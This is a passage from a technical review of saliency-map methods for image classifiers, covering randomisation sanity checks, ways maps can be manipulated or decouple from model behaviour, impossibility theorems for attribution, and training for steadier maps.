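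The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many scores changed sign but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation of a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

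This test supports a narrower conclusion than the first. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where one object sits on a black background. Another reviewer objected that the features useful for memorising a picture may be the same ones useful for classifying it, in which case similar maps would be correct.

### Edge detectors

An edge detector uses no trained model, so its output fails both tests. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like an edge detector's output and were also the least sensitive to randomisation. They analysed a network with a single filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, and traced the resemblance to how convolutional networks work.

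An untrained filter can produce a saliency map that marks an edge, as an example with a single row of pixels shows. The brightnesses are 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, continuing unchanged on both sides, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 2, −1, −2. Where the row is uniform, the response is negative and the ReLU is off. At the two positions next to the edge, the responses are 2·3 − 3 − 2·1 = 1 and 2·3 − 1 − 2·1 = 3, so the ReLU is on. Adding the weights applied to each pixel at these two positions gives gradients of 0, 2, 1, −3, −2 and 0, which are nonzero only at the two pixels on each side of the edge.

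The analysis covers a single layer, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks. A reviewer added that a one-layer convolutional network is largely an edge detector, so a map of edges might describe it correctly. A map that looks like a line drawing also doesn't necessarily fail the randomisation test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose maps can resemble edge detection, and tests it on 100 ImageNet pictures. The regions selected with the trained network and with the fully randomised one had an overlap of only 0.042, where 1 would mean identical regions.

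### Multiplying by the picture

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep the outline of the object for a simpler reason. Both methods multiply by the picture itself. Suppose the pier's pixels have a value of 0.9 and the dark water's pixels have a value of 0.1, and a random network gives both regions gradients with an average size of 1. The products then have average sizes of 0.9 and 0.1, so the pier looks nine times as important as the water. A different set of random weights would change the signs of the products but leave the same contrast. Adebayo and colleagues showed this effect by multiplying one picture by different random vectors instead of the gradient. The effect is strongest for images of digits, whose background pixels are all zero.

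Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the factor contributes by running Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the difference between picture and baseline. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from about the third stage of randomisation, and the SSIM was roughly half as high. They recommend comparing the two versions, which takes a minute or so.

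They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had adapted to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed after randomisation, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible outline for the multiplication to copy. The researchers also added up the scores along each list to get one score per word, so positive and negative values cancelled.

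The contrast between images and text is smaller than it first appears, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the two differently. They used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. When they used signed rank correlation for images, it also fell to about zero once the last layer was randomized, with or without the multiplication.

### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

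Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation can reproduce the picture almost exactly, even though it does not multiply its gradients by the picture. Their proof is for a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer.

For any small patch of the photograph, the ReLU switches off every filter that responds negatively, so the remaining filters all resemble the patch to some degree. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative signals in the backward pass, so it adds these filters together with only positive weights. Filters with the same response are equally likely to differ from the patch in one direction as in the opposite direction, so their differences cancel in the sum and leave the patch. Doing this for every patch redraws the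 photograph, whichever class the user asked about. The plain gradient keeps the negative signals, so it adds some filters and subtracts others at random, which produces noise.

The reconstruction needs many filters, but the number is realistic. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiment, 256 larger filters with random weights produced a recognisable image of the cat. Deconvnet produced noise in the same network, but it also reconstructed the cat once they added max pooling, because the recorded positions of the maxima show which filters responded.

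In a trained network the reconstruction is partial. Many trained filters in the first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This leaves the crisp outline that makes the method attractive. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the fully connected ones, the map hardly changed. So the map depends on some of what the network learned, but not on how the final layers combine the convolutional features into a score for "boat".

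Nie and colleagues ran two further experiments without changing the trained weights. In the first, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or Deconvnet, so Guided Backpropagation's maps for "boat" and "dock" would probably look the same. In the second, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the other two remained almost the same.

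### Rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in several other methods, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP passes only positive relevance, and each layer mixes it a little more. Imagine that every layer has two units, one on the hull's side and one on the pier's. The hull unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the hull unit below and 30 per cent to the pier unit. The pier unit passes 40 per cent to the hull unit below and 60 per cent to the other pier unit. Let the score for "boat" start with all its relevance on the hull unit and the score for "dock" with all of it on the pier unit:

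| Layers passed | Hull's share when explaining "boat" | Hull's share when explaining "dock" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

After five layers the two explanations are practically the same, though they began as opposites. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns any starting signal into a multiple of one fixed map. The last layer can then affect only the multiple, which rescaling the heatmap removes.

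The tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet pictures. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which use the same positive-only rule, also converged, as did PatternAttribution, Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad. For these methods, the maps for a random class and the correct class were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

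DeepLIFT did not converge, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. LRP's basic rule did not converge either, since in these networks it equals gradient times input. But allowing some negative relevance isn't always enough to prevent convergence, since LRP's alpha-beta rule still converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule below them helped only partly. On VGG-16, the upper layers could then make whole areas of the map brighter or dimmer, but could not change which details stood out within them.

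These failures went unnoticed for years partly because most benchmark images contain one labelled object. If a map outlines the only boat in a photograph, nobody can tell whether the method marked evidence for "boat" or just the most conspicuous object.

### Noise and surviving activations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed criticism of the weight test. Binder helped to create LRP, which often does badly on the test. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the patches that a map scored highest with blurred copies and recorded how the output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Their criticism starts from the conflict between this result and the weight test, since Guided Backpropagation does much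 worse than those three methods when the weights are randomised.

Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For patches of two maps A and B it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is 0 and the second factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore beat almost any real method. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the measure favours them for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

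Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to smooth water, no set of weights above them can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the water dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one channel responds to the hull ten times as strongly as another responds to the sky, and both get random weights. If the hull channel's contribution is positive, the chance that the sky channel's is larger is only about 3 per cent, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

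ResNets contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, which was the right result because the output had barely changed either.

Binder and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. Their argument about surviving activations doesn't answer Nie and colleagues' finding against Guided Backpropagation. Nie and colleagues changed only the class and left the trained network as it was, so surviving activations can't explain why the maps for two unrelated classes were the same. A map that outlines the main object can still do well when researchers blur the parts of the picture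 it marks as brightest, because those parts usually matter in a picture with one object. Binder and colleagues themselves call such tests imperfect, because blurring creates pictures unlike any the network was trained on.

### One object in the middle of the picture

Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of pictures distorts the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it. Their maps could then be similar and both be correct. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the network learns and which pictures researchers use to compare maps.

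They designed tasks in which the answer depends on a known part of the picture. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the change. In the third, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso, bananas and gondolas, and one from a group that included woks and baboons. The label always came from the first group, and the network reached about 77 per cent accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation's maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. With an espresso beside a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso.

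These results fit with those of Nie and colleagues. Training on paired pictures can teach the convolutional layers to suppress baboons, and Guided Backpropagation reflects those layers, but it could still give the same map for "espresso" and "gondola". Yona and Greenfeld show only a handful of examples and report no similarity scores, so they establish that the method can pass the test but don't measure how often it does. They also conclude that if both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

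### The weight test in 2026

Researchers still use the weight test, and now apply it well beyond photographs. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses it on a vision transformer, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and again finds methods whose maps keep some structure after full randomisation. On the transformer, the default version of the paper's own method, which is equivalent to alpha-beta LRP, did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.454 between its maps before and after randomisation. The paper also compares the routes that relevance takes through the trained and randomised networks. By this measure the two calculations had almost nothing in common, so the similarity appears only when the calculation is reduced to a map of pixels.

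Whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in maps of a small transformer for medical images appeared to fail, because their cosine similarity before and after randomisation was 0.963. But the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

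There is no agreed pass mark either. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports that the rank correlation for a steering model fell from 1.00 to 0.56, after a low of 0.44 partway through. It concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights and attributes the remaining similarity to the input, but another reader could take 0.56 as a warning. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models of the Earth's weather, adds a control by comparing the maps from the trained and random models with the input as well as with each other. For the boat photograph, this would show directly how much of the map is a copy of the picture.

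### What passing establishes

Passing the test shows that the map changes when the weights do. *GeoXplain* (2026), which tested four methods on a weather model, therefore treats passing as necessary for a trustworthy map but not as proof of scientific validity. A method that computed the gradient and then swapped the left and right halves of the map would pass, even though it would put the hull's importance on the pier. Grad-CAM passes by most accounts, yet in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted a strip of the picture that the network could not use.

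Someone whose saliency map for the label "boat" highlights a pier can rerun the method on a copy of the classifier with random weights, and then on the trained classifier for an unrelated label such as "teapot". If the pier is just as bright in both new maps, its brightness is no evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise boats by piers. If the pier fades in both, the map depends on training and on the chosen label, but the classifier might still label the photo "boat" if the pier were removed from it.

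## Can the map and the model's behaviour come apart?

The randomisation tests change a classifier and check whether its saliency map changes too. Researchers have also managed to change the map while keeping the predictions fixed, and to change the classifier's behaviour while keeping the attributions fixed, sometimes with very little effort.

### Moving the zero point

Software can store the same photograph in different ways. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pale pier might have a value of 0.9 and a dark hull a value of 0.2. Subtracting 1 from every pixel turns these into −0.1 and −0.8. A network trained on the original values can handle the new ones after a small repair. Each unit in its first layer computes wᵀx + b, so if the software adds a constant image m to every photograph, changing b to b − wᵀm cancels the shift:

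wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b.

The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the predictions and the gradients stay the same.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built such a pair of networks for handwritten digits, with m equal to −1 everywhere. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones. In the boat photograph, if both regions have a gradient of 1, gradient times input gives the pier 0.9 and the hull 0.2 before the shift, and the pier −0.1 and the hull −0.8 after it. On a heatmap of absolute values, the brightest region moves from the pier to the hull.

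Integrated Gradients passed this test with a black baseline, because black shifts along with the picture. The black baseline fails when the shift varies across the picture. Kindermans and colleagues chose the shift m to make the gradient-times-input map for one digit show a hand-drawn cat, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

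The Integrated Gradients map is still correct for its baseline. For the original network, the black baseline is equivalent to a picture that contains the cat pattern, and the map compares the digit with that picture. But someone who had only the map and the words "black baseline" could not know this.

### Small changes to the photograph

The map can also change when the network stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The label stayed the same. Even when the changes were random, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000, whether the map came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. Random changes did not change the overall shape of the maps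 much, though, so a viewer might not notice the difference.

Deliberate changes distorted the map more. Ghorbani and colleagues adjusted the pixels step by step to change the map as much as possible, and kept only images that the model still gave the original label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Given a photograph x and a target map T, they searched for a picture x′ close to x that minimises

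‖map(x′) − T‖² + γ · ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²,

where γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. They tested six methods on 100 photographs each, using the map of another photograph as the target. The new maps closely resembled the targets, every label stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. For one picture, the map spelled out the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

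The gradient can change sharply while the score stays the same. Suppose the boat score is the larger of h and p, the amounts of hull and pier evidence. When h = 1 and p = 0.99, the score is 1, and the gradient is 1 for the hull and 0 for the pier. Swapping the values of h and p leaves the score at 1 but swaps the two gradients. On a graph of h against p, the points with a score of 1 form an L-shaped line. The gradient is perpendicular to that line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner.

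Dombrowski and colleagues trace the fragility of gradient maps to corners like this one. In a ReLU network, the pictures with the same output form a surface of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. The researchers replace each ReLU with a rounded version,

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)),

which is rounder when β is smaller. They prove that, under mild conditions, the gradient, scaled to length 1, then differs between two nearby pictures with the same output by at most β · C · d. Here C depends on the weights, and d is the distance between the pictures along the surface. On a strongly curved surface that distance can be much larger than the straight-line distance, so two almost identical pictures can have very different maps.

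Ghorbani and colleagues add that pictures contain many numbers. Suppose a unit has one weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, and each weight has size 1/388, so that their squares add up to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's total by about 3.9. This shift can carry the unit past a corner even though no single pixel has changed visibly.

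They also argue that these results do not show that the methods are broken. The gradient correctly gives the network's slope at both pictures, but that slope changes abruptly between them. The method matters too, since Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate than the other two methods on the same network. This fits the claim in the title of *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). If the boat photograph is one frame of a video, its gradient map can be correct for that frame but a poor guide to the next.

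### Retraining the classifier to change its maps

Someone who controls the classifier can change its maps for every photograph at once. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. Instead of fixing the model, the developer retrains it so that the maps given to a regulator no longer show this. Heo and colleagues did the equivalent with ImageNet classifiers by minimising

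classification error + λ · (distance between the current maps and the desired ones).

In one version the desired map highlighted the frame around the picture, whatever the picture showed. For Grad-CAM, the results on photographs not used in training were:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps successfully changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
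| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

In another version, they tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. The swap worked for most pictures on ResNet50 with Grad-CAM and on VGG19 with LRP, but almost never on DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues checked whether retraining had changed what the network used, which would make the new maps correct. They tested a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to make Grad-CAM's brightest regions fade, and found that it still relied on much the same regions as before, although its maps highlighted others. Removing pixels in the order given by the original maps reduced the output of the old and new networks almost equally. Removing them in the order given by the new maps reduced the output less than removing them at random.

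By most accounts, Grad-CAM passes the weight randomisation test, so passing doesn't protect a method against this kind of manipulation. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Its maps looked convincingly wrong only after the researchers sacrificed about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures with the correct label among the five highest scores).

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a geometric reason why such retraining works. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels, and a network's outputs on them do not determine its slope in directions that lead away from them. Suppose the hull evidence h equals the pier evidence p in every available photograph. The scores 2h, 2p and h + p are then equal on all of them, but their gradients with respect to (h, p) are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The three classifiers would score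 an empty pier differently, so here the different maps reflect a real difference in behaviour that cannot be detected using the available photographs.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Two networks can also give the same probabilities for every possible picture and still have different gradient maps. A class's probability depends only on the differences between the class scores, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can itself be a function of the picture. If g(x) is added to every score, then

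new score for class c = S_c(x) + g(x),

new gradient for class c = ∂S_c/∂x + ∂g/∂x.

The probabilities are the same as before, but the gradient of g can be anything.

Take a classifier with two labels, "boat" and "dock". Its boat score is 3h + 2p and its dock score is always 0. Adding −2p to both gives a second classifier:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Boat score | 3h + 2p | 3h |
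| Dock score | 0 | −2p |
| Gradient of the boat score (hull, pier) | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Probability of "boat", hull and pier in view | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Probability of "boat", pier removed | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The pier raises the probability of "boat" equally in both classifiers, but it is dark on the second classifier's map. Adding 10p instead would make the pier four times as bright as the hull, again without changing any probability.

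The problem also affects Grad-CAM. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a VGG19 network in this way and tested Grad-CAM on a photograph with a football. The heatmap computed from the class score was stuck in the upper left corner, while the one computed from the probability did not change.

One remedy is to explain the difference between two class scores, because g cancels. In both classifiers the boat score minus the dock score is 3h + 2p. Another remedy is to use the gradient of the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. But this gradient is close to zero when the classifier is confident. With hull and pier both in view, it is about −0.02 for the hull and −0.013 for the pier, small enough for slight irregularities from training to outweigh it. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny, rapid ripple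 in the loss can dominate its gradient. A ripple 0.001 high can have a slope of 10 if it repeats quickly enough.

If the gradients of class scores can be arbitrary, we need to explain why ordinary networks produce recognisable maps. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the score for "boat" also roughly measures how typical a picture is of boat photographs. The gradient would then show which changes make the picture more typical, and a pier could be bright on the map because boat photographs often contain piers, whether or not it helps to tell boats from other classes.

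To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra terms that strengthened or weakened the match between scores and typicality. They then removed the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from networks that had a better match. These maps even identified a standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports the hypothesis and suggests that such a map can partly reflect the photographs rather than the particular classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of class scores to explain classifiers unless training has constrained the gradients.

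### Equal attributions, different behaviour

The reverse question is how the classifier could behave, given one attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over the orders in which the features could appear.

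One feature is enough to see the problem. Let t be the amount of pier evidence, with 0 at the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Completeness then forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the score f does in between:

| Score f(t) | Attribution | Slope at t = 1 | Score at t = 0.9 | Score at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | +1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3t − 2t² | 1 | −1 | 1.08 | 1 |
| t(1 − t) | 0 | −1 | 0.09 | 0 |

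The functions t and 3t − 2t² receive the same attribution, but making the pier slightly fainter lowers the first score and raises the second. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that making the pier more visible would raise the score. For t(1 − t), the attribution is 0, although the score responds to the pier just as strongly as in the other rows.

Classifiers that behave identically near the photograph can also get different attributions. Suppose a fourth function falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.8 as t goes from 0 to 0.8, and equals t above that. It is identical to t near the photograph, but its attribution is 0 instead of 1. By linearity, adding any function of the hull to the score leaves the pier's attribution unchanged, so these examples extend to pictures with many features.

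The theorem concerns someone who uses an attribution to decide between two descriptions of the classifier, such as "the score does not respond to small changes in the pier" and "it does". The person's rule has two success rates. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "it does" when that is true, and specificity is the probability of answering "it does not" when that is true. Each is taken for the classifier on which the rule does worst. If the method is complete and linear, then for any such rule

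specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Bilodeau and colleagues call it random guessing when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Flipping a coin without looking at the map gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "it does" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a sum higher than 1.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary over a range around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the photograph with a few linear pieces farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models the attributions do reveal the behaviour.

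An attribution can still correctly measure something else. In the one-feature examples, it equals the change in the score when the pier goes from the baseline to its present value, which is useful to someone who wants to replace the pier with the baseline. This no longer holds when regions interact. In the earlier example where the score levels off at 1, the pier received half the credit, although removing it didn't change the score.

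The plain gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it does show how the score responds to a sufficiently small change. It may be wrong about larger changes. For 3t − 2t², the slope at the photograph is −1, which suggests that removing the pier would raise the score by 1, but the score would actually fall by 1. How small the change must be depends on the classifier. When the score was the larger of h = 1 and p = 0.99, the gradient was reliable only until the pier evidence had grown by 0.01.

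### Do trained networks behave this badly?

The theorem shows that for any attribution there are possible classifiers with either behaviour, but not that training tends to produce them. A rule could work for nearly every trained network and still have a worst-case sensitivity of zero because of a few strange ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that the problem is not confined to rare cases. They consider scores of the form a·tⁿ − t, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and prove that for certain baselines the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They chose these functions for convenience, so the percentages don't carry over to image classifiers.

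The other evidence comes from experiments on trained networks. For each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), the researchers trained ten convolutional networks and computed attributions for 20 test pictures. They sampled ten pixels and varied each by up to 10 per cent of its range. They then tested whether the attributions could predict which would raise the output more, brightening or darkening the pixel, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the picture) all did little better than random guessing. The last three did much better than chance on some tabular datasets.

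These results count against reading a map pixel by pixel. They are weaker evidence about the pier, which covers thousands of pixels and could have a much larger effect than any one of them. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test whole regions.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the classifier on many altered inputs and recording whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. If the output doesn't respond to the feature, no run will find a change, so the specificity is 1. If it does respond, n random runs find the change with a probability of at least

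1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the largest alteration to the feature and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. The guarantee also depends on L, which users of a deep network rarely know.

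### Training for steadier maps

If sharp corners in the network make its maps unstable, a smoother network should have steadier ones. Dombrowski and colleagues smooth only the calculation of the map, using softplus with β around 1, and leave the predictions unchanged. This recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures, and it takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed map, but this is harder than manipulating the original one.

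Other researchers change the training, for example by adding adversarially altered pictures. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that structures from the picture are easier to recognise in the maps of networks that resist such alterations. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) used alterations designed to change the maps themselves, which made gradient maps of handwritten digits much steadier with little effect on accuracy. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes the link between steady predictions and steady maps in terms of Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change.

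Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The researchers motivate this with a bound for a single unit with score H(wᵀx):

change in the gradient ≤ (largest |H″|) · ‖w‖² · (change in the picture),

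where H″ measures how sharply H bends. But the gradient of a single unit is always a multiple of w, so in this model only the brightness of the whole map can change. The bound therefore doesn't cover the shift from hull to pier that makes a map misleading, and the case for the smoothing block rests on the experiments.

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise that left the label unchanged, adversarial training made the maps steadier, and adding the smoothing block made them steadier still. But accuracy on ImageNette fell from 96.3 per cent with ordinary training to 70.8 per cent with adversarial training and 66.6 per cent with both.

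A second measure, relative output stability, gave a different ranking. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and lower values are better. Ordinary networks had the best values on all three datasets, for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training made the values worse, and the smoothing block partly reversed this. However, blocks with mean or median filters beat ordinary networks in some cases, including on ImageNette.

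The two measures can disagree because adversarial training also makes the scores more stable. If noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10 per cent and its scores by 0.1, the ratio of map change to score change is 1. If it changes a robust network's map by only 6 per cent and its scores by 0.05, the ratio is 1.2, which counts as worse even though the map changed less.

### Are steadier maps more faithful?

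*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, because findings that hold across different interpretations are more likely to reflect the model. This is plausible when explanations vary because of noise. A map that looks completely different after an invisible change to the image is also little use to someone who wants to know how the classifier treats boats in general.

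But a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly steady and reveal nothing about the classifier. Smoothing can also remove a correct detail. Suppose a score is the larger of the hull evidence h and the pier evidence p, computed as p + ReLU(h − p). In a photograph with a hull and no pier (h = 1, p = 0), the true gradients are 1 for the hull and 0 for the pier, because pier evidence doesn't change the score until it exceeds the hull evidence. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus with β = 1 changes the gradients to 0.73 and 0.27. The smoothed map is steadier, but it gives the pier credit for a score it doesn't affect in this photograph.

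Stability can conflict with faithfulness across classifiers too. When two features tend to occur together, as boats and piers do, equally accurate classifiers may rely on them to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful and stable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that if one good classifier relies more on the hull and another relies more on the pier, a single ranking of the two features must be wrong about one of the classifiers.

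Measurements give no simple answer either. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) filtered out the unstable parts of maps and found that some of them then scored slightly lower on the usual measures of faithfulness, but higher on new measures that reward robust features. Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the output fell, with larger values counting as more faithful:

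| Method and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Gradient, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients, ImageNette | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

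The steadier networks did better in most rows, but each column covers different networks. A network may lose more of its output because its map is better or because missing pixels disrupt the network more. Srinivas and Fleuret had the same problem, so they also tested all their maps on one standard network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that such scores depend on how many pixels the test removes at a time and what replaces them.

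Bhusal and colleagues also surveyed 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated gradient maps for 20 pictures from 1 to 5. Their ratings of whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their ratings of whether the map made them trust the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 per cent found the smoothed version the most comprehensible. One student praised a map because it "better matches the object". These answers measure plausibility, since the students had no way to check what the networks used.

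Retraining also produces a different classifier, whose steadier map can't explain the original classifier. The new classifier may depend more on context, as adversarially trained ResNets did in the noise tests by Moayeri and colleagues. If a boat classifier changed in the same way, a steady, bright pier on its map could accurately show that retraining had made the pier matter more.

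## Can saliency maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Someone inspecting a new classifier usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. A heatmap that pointed to an unsuspected one would be useful even if its details were unreliable, because the person could test for it directly. The best-known example involves photographs of horses.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

The Fisher vector classifier that recognised boats by the water also seemed to recognise horses well. Its average precision for horses on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 80.45 per cent, compared with 81.60 per cent for the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two classifiers' LRP heatmaps for a photograph of a horse and rider. The relevance was mainly on the horse and rider for the network, but mainly on a small tag in the lower left corner, naming the source of the picture, for the Fisher vector classifier.

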